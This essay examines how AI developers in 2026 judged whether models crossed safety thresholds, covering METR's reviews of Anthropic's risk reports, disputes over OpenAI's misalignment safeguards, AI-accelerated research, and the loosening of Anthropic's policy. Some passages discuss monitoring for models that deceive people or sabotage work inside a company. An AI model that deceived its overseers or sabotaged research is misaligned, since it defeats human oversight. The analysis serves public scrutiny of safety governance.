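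Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff, which asked whether better scaffolding and tools were more than 50% likely to make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. Staff said that the model had plenty of "raw power" but couldn't manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to weigh priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady over the past year.

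An outside review published in May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that the risk was very low but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it. Most of its criticisms concern the survey.

The most serious problem is with the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who all thought the chance was 49% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was 1%. Of those two estimates, only 1% would support a rating of "very low". METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any number.

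METR also looked at how Anthropic arrived at "none". Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five because their answers implied more risk, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some of the other eleven may also have misunderstood the question, in a way that made the model look weaker, but the follow-up couldn't have caught those mistakes. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

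One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR wrote in its original review that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one didn't answer.

The survey's wording may also have influenced people. Its title included ASL-4, the stricter level of protection that a positive result would have brought closer, and staff read in its opening line that their answers were one of the main inputs to the ASL-4 decision. The key question was in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered both the wording and the small number of people surveyed minor problems.

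METR is also sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff overestimated AI in the same way, the survey would have overstated the danger. But judging how much a tool helps today is different from predicting what it could do with three months of improvements, and METR especially doubts people's ability to judge the upper limits of a model they haven't used for long.

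Two further objections would apply even to a perfect survey. The first is that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment and analysing the results while people chose the overall direction. The second is that Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably true but wanted to see evidence.

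METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by the time of the review the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of science. METR says it would likely have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only had the evidence in the original report. Much of the outside evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model.

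METR then revised its review to account for two small corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would state that one person never directly answered the main question, and would add the word "modest" to the report's description of the scaffolding improvements, since the survey had used that word. METR dropped two of its objections as a result but did not change its overall verdict on the evidence.

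It would be unfair to call this simply explaining away. Anthropic published the 0.613 score next to the 0.6 line it exceeded. It had also surveyed staff about earlier models, so it didn't invent the method to escape an awkward result, and its conclusion was probably correct. But the burden of proof shifted. The 0.6 line was part of a rule-out standard, so a model that scored higher needed other strong evidence that it was below the threshold. In the survey, Anthropic asked staff a rule-in question, whether the model had more likely than not crossed the threshold. A model with a 40% chance of having crossed it would have failed the first standard but passed the second.

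### Low risk, but for which reason?

Anthropic was less confident in its next report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", mainly because of what Mythos 5 did in the AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported the lower rating, but as a precaution it chose the more worrying reading over the harmless one. The report also rated the risk from automated research as "low", up from "very low" in February, and Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

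METR reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to have good goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

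Whether a low risk rating is likely to hold for the next model depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because its goals are good, a more capable model with the same goals should also be safe, but if it is safe only because it can't do much damage, the next model may not be. A reader who sees only the word "low" can't tell which reason applies. A developer that reports "low" several times in a row may therefore appear to have a growing record of safety when its models are getting closer to being able to do serious damage.

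The doubt about detection also limits how much the rating can reassure anyone. Suppose a developer's methods would give a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should still think there is about a 14% chance after reading the report. These figures are invented, but any assessment that would usually miss the problem has the same weakness.

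Giving reviewers more access removes the suspicion that a developer is hiding something, but it doesn't make an ambiguous result clear. The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered automated research. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had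 already crossed the early warning threshold.

### Does a second round of tests settle it?

Google DeepMind deals with ambiguity by testing in two stages. A model that reaches an alert threshold gets closer attention before the company decides whether the model has reached the critical level.

Two Google models from 2025 show how this worked at first. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for its first critical level on cyberattacks, but not the critical level itself. It responded by planning to test its models' hacking abilities more often and to speed up its work on safeguards. In August 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning about a problem, had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, and said it needed further evaluation to determine whether the model had reached the critical level.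 Google released both models to customers. Google's 2026 framework keeps the alert thresholds, and its safety report on the newer Gemini 4 Argon still assesses the model one critical level at a time.

Testing in this order makes sense because cheap tests can cover every model, while expensive ones, such as trials with human participants, can wait until there is some cause for concern. Google deliberately sets the alert below the critical level, so a model that triggers it often won't have reached that level. Treating every alert as a crossing would defeat the purpose of the buffer.

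If a developer runs a second stage of testing only after a worrying result, that stage can only make the final verdict more lenient. Suppose that 20% of the models a developer tests have crossed a threshold. The first stage sets off an alert for 95% of those models and for 40% of the rest. After an alert, the chance that a model has crossed is about 37%. The developer then runs a harder test, which detects 80% of the models that have crossed and wrongly flags 10% of those that haven't. If the model passes this test, the chance that it has crossed falls to about 12%.

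That does reduce the doubt, and it may be enough to justify carrying on, but it doesn't prove the model is safe. By the earlier formula, 12% would still be too high if leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be nine times as bad as protecting a harmless one. The two stages together also catch only 76% of the models that have crossed the threshold, while the first stage alone caught 95%. If both stages use similar tasks, their errors will tend to coincide, and the second result will add less than these figures suggest.

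Anthropic's survey had the same structure on a smaller scale. The five worrying answers got a second look, but the eleven reassuring ones did not. A developer can avoid the bias by also retesting some of the models that didn't set off an alert, which would show how often the first stage misses a dangerous model.

What the developer does during the second stage probably matters more than the statistics. If it applies the stronger safeguards as soon as the alert goes off, and removes them only if the second test shows that they aren't needed, the extra testing adds very little risk. If it releases the model with its existing safeguards and keeps testing, it has in effect adopted a rule-in standard until the tests are finished. A new model may replace the old one before then, and testing can start again without the developer having to say whether the first model crossed the threshold. Google's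 plan to speed up its safeguards for Gemini 2.5 Pro did more than postpone action, because it committed the company to work it would need if the next model reached the critical level. But an alert that leads only to more tests postpones action unless the developer has set a deadline for deciding and said what it will do if the answer is still unclear.

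## Disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed

A developer and its critics can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. They may interpret the framework's wording differently, or compare the same measurement with different baselines. In 2026, OpenAI had a dispute about wording, and Anthropic had a longer one about both wording and baselines.

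### An unwritten condition at OpenAI

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's framework requires protections against misuse for any model with that rating. Before OpenAI uses such a model on a large scale internally, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself deceives people or sabotages their work.

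The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

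The Midas Project has the better case on the wording. The requirement depends on the cybersecurity rating and on internal use, and doesn't mention autonomy. Someone reading only the framework would not have guessed there was another condition.

OpenAI's reading makes more sense as an account of the rule's purpose. A model that loses track of its work after an hour can't run a long campaign of sabotage, however good it is at finding software flaws. But OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied and offered the model's lack of autonomy as evidence that light safeguards were enough. It would then have had to prove the point, but under its own reading the requirement didn't apply.

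That reading also makes the outcome depend on long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI has set no threshold. The framework lists it as a subject for research, so nobody outside the company can check how much autonomy would have been too much. OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's hacking skill as enough for a High rating, but despite its doubts about autonomy, it relied on its belief that the model fell short.

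None of this is strong evidence of bad faith. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rating the model below High, and it explained its reading of the clause openly in the system card. Outsiders can't tell when anyone at OpenAI first thought of the autonomy condition. A 2025 memo mentioning the condition would show that OpenAI had simply drafted the clause badly. Without such a memo, they can't tell whether OpenAI would have rejected this reading before it needed to rely on it.

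### What counts as a doubling

One of the two ways to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is to have a model that can replace the company's whole research staff, and nobody in the dispute thinks it has one. Anthropic tests for this partly with CoBench, in which models try to diagnose problems that its staff have already solved. The company's strongest internal model in July, known only as Model 2, scored 62.8%. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic thinks a full substitute for its staff would score about 85%.

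The dispute is about the other route, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic sets these conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in the overall capabilities of AI.
- The pace must be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
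- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

The conditions set different standards of proof. Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling itself, which is close to a rule-in standard. The standard for the cause is much easier to meet, because automation only has to be a plausible explanation. A company that believed its pace had doubled could not rule out having crossed the threshold just by showing that hiring might be responsible.

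"Expect" is the hardest word to apply, because the policy doesn't specify a probability or date. Many people at Anthropic presumably expect AI to double the pace of progress eventually, and on a literal reading, that would have met this condition years ago. Anthropic must mean a doubling expected within some shorter period, but that could be three months or two years. The company also has to decide whether a 40% chance of a doubling counts as expecting one.

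Even the definition of progress takes some care. Anthropic stresses that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the rate of progress. In its example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, because computing power for training triples and better methods make it go three times as far. Doubling the rate of progress would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only triples, better methods would have to supply a factor of 27, which is three years' worth of normal improvement in one year.

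The effect on their productivity would have to be larger still. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and AI does not give them more of it. In the standard economic model that Cotra uses, if labour and experimental computing power matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of improvement in methods takes nine times the labour. Cotra considers a rate two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labour, and then raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain.

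Both sides therefore have numbers that sound relevant and are easy to misuse. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, a doubling of output per researcher would leave Anthropic well short of its threshold. The eightfold figure measures the amount of code merged rather than the rate of progress, so it does not prove that the threshold has been crossed. It is also a mistake to dismiss the threshold because eight times the code has plainly not produced eight times the progress.

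### Just under two

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also gave METR a private version with fewer redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

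METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for an acceleration of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

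The public statement was accurate in that it matched Anthropic's central estimate. But readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97, and only 1.97 is a reason to start preparing. The lowest answer in Anthropic's February staff survey was vague in the same way.

Anthropic did not publicly claim to be certain that it was still below the threshold. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company had become "less confident" of this because its models were becoming too capable for even its best tests. Anthropic also said more about causes than it would have needed to if it were set on denying a crossing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its view that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but that its models had been "a key factor in the faster trends continuing" through mid-July.

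METR could rate the risk from the July models as low and still think a crossing plausible, because the threshold is supposed to come before the danger. In the August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Anthropic calls a doubled pace "a potential early warning". Anthropic most fears a situation in which AI research accelerates itself and produces a thousandfold to ten-billionfold effective gain within a year. So a lack of harm doesn't show that the threshold wasn't crossed.

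According to Zinner, METR also reported that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. This is probably the best evidence that the August statement was an honest judgement, because the METR researchers had seen the private figures, had no financial interest in the answer, and still tended to agree with Anthropic.

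The choice of words is harder to defend. Anthropic knew that a crossing was plausible and published the more reassuring half of its assessment. It may have been protecting information that would help competitors, the reason it gave for its redactions generally, but it is not obvious how the sentence "we may already exceed a factor of 2" would help anyone build a better model. If Anthropic's central estimate had been 2.03, with the same suspicion that it was too high, would the public version have explained at length why the true figure might be below two? If so, Anthropic was treating doubt as worth mentioning only when it was reassuring.

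### What METR found

METR could see much more of Anthropic's work than any other outsider. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

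Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. This estimate is limited to well-specified tasks, the kind benchmarks can grade, whereas Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities in general, including open-ended work on which progress may be slower.

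The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above two. Anthropic has not crossed the threshold if the evidence must show a crossing (a rule-in standard), but it clearly has if the evidence must rule one out (a rule-out standard).

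The interval also omits most of the possible sources of error. Brinsa explains that it covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about which models belong in the comparison. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is assumed to be distributed, and METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

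| What goes into the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| Main analysis, with unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The difference between the top two rows comes from models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos models, and then went back to its old pace. That argument is hard to defend once the internal models are included. Outsiders who disputed the acceleration before November may have been reasonable, since the data that would have changed their minds was inside the company.

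METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation would weaken the case that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but the second would hardly affect it. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could choose the first explanation without saying anything false.

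METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as a cause of the acceleration. It judged that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The team called that percentage subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the causes. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

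Suppose that the pace of progress has exactly doubled and that AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Someone could argue that AI has not doubled the pace, because AI alone raised it to only 1.8 times its old level. The policy doesn't support that argument, since it requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial part of the cause. But the short description that most people use, "AI doubling the pace of progress", does seem to support it, and someone summarizing the policy for the public could easily confuse the two tests.

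In informal Slack polls, staff also told METR that Anthropic's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The figure is close to the tenfold increase in labour that Cotra calculated, so the polls are at least compatible with a doubled pace. But METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, and nobody has checked the twelvefold figure in a similar way.

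Readers cannot check much of this reasoning either. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential material that might "accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to move faster.

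The reason for these redactions is respectable on safety grounds as well as commercial ones, since someone worried about AI would not want to publish a method for speeding up AI research. But it will also apply to nearly all the best evidence about this threshold, because the more AI speeds up Anthropic's research, the more valuable the details become and the more there is to redact. METR could at least tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions, which makes it harder for the company to remove only the unfavorable findings.

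### Choosing the baseline

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare Anthropic's present pace with, and that choice can decide whether the threshold has been crossed. As an invented example, suppose a capability index has risen by 24 points in the past year.

| Baseline | Points per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest run over three model generations | 14 | 1.7 |
| Average of the whole earlier period | 12.5 | 1.9 |
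| Slow stretch just before the acceleration | 11 | 2.2 |
| Estimate for this year if AI had not helped | 10 | 2.4 |

The measured progress is the same in every row. Anthropic's policy requires a doubling against both the fastest earlier run and the estimate without AI, so the higher baseline applies and the company in this example has not crossed the threshold. Someone who used the average would say the company narrowly missed the threshold, and someone who used either of the lower baselines would say it clearly crossed.

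METR's main comparison used a single period, March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If so, a comparison with Anthropic's fastest sustained run would give a ratio below 1.9. This objection is fair. The policy named the fastest run as a baseline before METR published its estimate, so Anthropic would not be inventing the objection to escape the threshold.

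The baseline could also be too high. The policy counts only progress made "in the absence of significant AI contributions", but it gives no date on which those contributions became significant. Anthropic's staff were already using AI to write code during 2025. If AI was helping significantly by the middle of that year, the later months don't belong in the baseline. In the example, suppose the fastest run took place in those months and the next fastest was 11.8 points a year. Removing the fastest run raises the ratio from 1.7 to just over 2, so both baselines put the company past the threshold.

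The estimate for a year without AI is even easier to dispute, because nobody can observe that year. If researchers were running out of easy improvements, progress might have slowed without AI, in which case AI's true effect is larger than the historical comparison suggests. Under the July 2026 wording, a steady pace does not count as a crossing, even if the pace would have slowed without AI.

The actual estimates are close enough to two for small adjustments to matter. A baseline 5% lower would turn 1.9 into 2, and one 1.5% lower would do the same for 1.97. An analyst could defensibly make either adjustment, for example by dropping one model with an unusually bad score. Publishing the starting date, the models in the comparison and the resulting baseline figure before measuring the new pace is the safest protection against choosing a convenient baseline.

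### Three filings and a system card

While METR was finishing its assessment, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires filing a prospectus that describes the company's risks. Zinner compared three versions of the passage about this threshold.

On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It also said it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had already missed one acceleration until afterwards. METR published its two documents three days later.

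On 6 November, Cotra wrote that, judging from the public assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra based this on the finding that progress had been about twice as fast since October 2025 and that AI was probably the main reason it was still so fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

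On 10 November, Anthropic filed a version in which it "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It removed the sentence about not having designated any model, and wrote that it was still assessing the data and the implications of the determination. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

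Anthropic's newest released model is Claude Mythos 5.2, and its system card carries the date 9 November, one day earlier than the filing. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Someone who read only the prospectus would have come away with the opposite impression.

Zinner points out that both can be true, since the card concerns a single model and the determination concerns where the company's research is going. The policy permits this because the pace of progress is a fact about a series of models, and the word "expect" lets Anthropic act on a forecast. Zinner also gives a good reason to allow forecasts. Benchmark scores lag behind the research that produced them, so if Anthropic waited until the scores proved a doubling, the faster research would have been under way for months.

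Several of Anthropic's commitments apply to a "highly capable" model, which its policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this same threshold. One of them guarantees a full external review when a risk report is heavily redacted. If Anthropic has met the threshold but none of its models has, it is unclear whether that guarantee applies yet. Its promise to delay development if it is far enough ahead of its competitors is worded more broadly, and also covers a highly capable model that it will develop imminently. Anthropic may well resolve these questions cautiously, but the wording would let it acknowledge that it has met the threshold while postponing some of the duties that follow.

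The policy also lists safeguards that Anthropic plans to have in place at the threshold, including ambitious security research projects and an "eyes on everything" system. This system would log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. After reading the August report, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not that close to completing these safeguards. Declaring the threshold crossed early therefore had a disadvantage for the company, because it drew attention to unfinished work.

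Mowshowitz had predicted that if a developer's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. Anthropic's determination counts against the prediction. The company had an estimate just below two, wide error bars and an outside evaluator whose staff mostly leaned towards "not crossed" for July. It could have kept saying "not yet" for some time, and few people could have proved it wrong.

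Anthropic's reasons for doing the opposite are less clear. Concern about safety would explain it, and so would new evidence from models that only the company had. But the determination appeared in a prospectus, and lawyers tend to want every plausible risk included in such a document because investors can sue if an important one is left out. Investors might also find the news attractive, because a company whose product speeds up its own improvement could pull ahead of its rivals. The case for pessimism about thresholds relies on a commercial incentive to deny crossing them, but for this threshold that incentive may be weak or even reversed.

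The public and investors got different information at different times. In August the public got "not yet by a factor of 2" without the remark that exceeding that factor was plausible. In late September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave an estimate of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Investors learned of the crossing in November, from an amended paragraph on risk. Readers still don't know which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR was not allowed to publish the forecasts it had seen. A determination based on expectation is more cautious than one based on observation but harder to check, and Anthropic could withdraw it just as quietly if its expectations changed.

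### Google DeepMind and the question of cause

Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

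Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International published his remarks on 29 November under the headline *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company can release models more often without making more progress per year. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to later models, or using "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean the ordinary use of coding tools. AI could also be a major factor in progress that is no faster than before, if it is offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Anthropic's policy now excludes that last case from its threshold.

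When a score comes in above the trend, its cause affects what to expect from the next model. If the score came from a large purchase of computing power, progress should return to the trend once spending levels off. If it came from AI doing the research, the next model may improve faster still. One high score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, particularly when a developer increases its spending and its use of AI at the same time. METR could rule out training compute as the cause at Anthropic only because it had seen the company's internal figures. An outsider would need the same kind of data from Google to test Google's explanation.

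Google reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is less direct evidence than it appears, because it shows that AI had not replaced Google's engineers but doesn't show whether AI had sped them up. If each change took a human ten minutes instead of two hours, the share that needed a human could stay at 88% while the work went twelve times as fast. The steady capability index is much better evidence, as long as it measures the abilities that matter and Google chose it before seeing the results.

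Kavukcuoglu's remark doesn't show that Google hid an acceleration in October. Google was assessing a risk, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about successful products, and people naturally emphasise different things in those settings. But a developer should be able to give both audiences the same explanation of its progress. If AI was a major factor in the gains, Google's next safety report should estimate how large a factor it was, and if it was a minor one, Google should correct the published interview.

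## Revising the framework as a threshold comes near

A developer that accepts a test result can still avoid the response it promised by changing the rule. Suppose its framework calls for new safeguards once a model can pass half of a set of tasks, and a model passes 55%. The developer could reinterpret the evidence by arguing that the tasks were too easy, or it could accept the 55% and revise the framework by raising the threshold to 60%.

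Outsiders can catch a revision more easily than an excuse, because they can compare the two texts. When OpenAI said that its misalignment rule had an unwritten condition about autonomy, nobody outside the company could tell when it had first thought of that condition. An amendment would have been dated. But a revision applies to every later model, while an excuse covers only one, and a developer that follows the new rule isn't breaking any promise still in force. California law makes large developers publish a justification for any material change to their frameworks, but it doesn't prevent such changes.

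Developers have loosened their frameworks in five main ways:

- They raise or narrow a threshold, so that fewer models cross it.
- They weaken the required safeguards, so that crossing it costs less.
- They turn a promise into an aim.
- They add an exception for what rivals do.
- They drop a category of risk, and no longer have to test for it.

Anthropic's policy has at least one example of each.

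### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic keeps a public log of revisions to its framework (Anthropic, 2026). It has published nine versions since September 2023, and most of the eight revisions loosened some parts and tightened others.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication no longer triggers safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI research |
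| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests early | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Regular risk reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling researchers' productivity clearly doesn't count | Replacing the research staff counts |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Trust can demand outside review |
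| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold covers fewer kinds of help | It covers less extreme weapons |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Doubled progress must beat a second baseline | Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

The first version tied each level of ability to a set of safeguards that Anthropic called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set in place in time.

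One of the 2023 triggers was autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself to new computers and keep running without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint, which would lead to more tests and faster preparation but not automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3. A week later, it released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the lower ASL-2 safeguards.

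The same revision replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that Anthropic argue each model was far enough from the thresholds. This put the burden of proof on the company, as a rule-out standard does, but left outsiders with fewer fixed scores to hold it to. Anthropic said that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, and that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious.

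Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and the new version extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic said that rushing made the tests worse, which is probably true. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to show the sixfold buffer mentioned in the policy, and the new version dropped that figure. These lapses were small, but in both cases Anthropic missed a requirement and then relaxed it.

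In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said thresholds don't naturally come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Less than two months later, it released its first ASL-3 model, so the old promise would have required it to define its ASL-4 tests by then.

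### A change eight days before a release

That model was Claude Opus 4, which came out on 22 May 2025. Under the rules at the time, Anthropic could normally deploy a model only if it was far from the thresholds or had the ASL-3 safeguards in place. On 14 May, Anthropic relaxed the requirements for one of those safeguards.

The ASL-3 security standard did not require Anthropic to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled people inside the company working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak that works on almost any question than from theft. Few employees could steal the model, so Anthropic thought they added little to the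 risk. The threat from automated research at that level was mostly that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, since a jailbreak takes fewer resources than stealing the weights and needs no inside access. The argument about numbers is weaker, because a single employee could steal the weights and post them online, giving everyone an unguarded model that Anthropic could not take back. For its own weapons threshold, Google DeepMind now recommends security against insiders who lack state backing, so experts can evidently disagree about this.

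Anthropic cited no new finding about insiders, and its reasons would have been just as good in October 2024, when it last rewrote the standard. The simplest explanation for the timing is that the company had to check its security against the standard before the release and noticed that the standard required more than the company thought necessary or could deliver, though outsiders can't tell which.

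### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

The biggest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Until then, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Security is one example. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that a model able to do complex AI research independently would need stronger security, potentially ASL-4 or higher. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a standard for resisting most operations by the world's best state-backed hackers. For itself, it promises ambitious research projects on security, which it could complete without reaching that standard.

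Anthropic also introduced a roadmap of safety goals, which it called "not hard commitments but rather public goals" that it would grade itself on. It said it would try not to lower a goal just because it was falling short. By April it had achieved two of the goals. One was to launch the security projects, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for running them. The roadmap can therefore become more demanding over time, but Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if it misses a goal.

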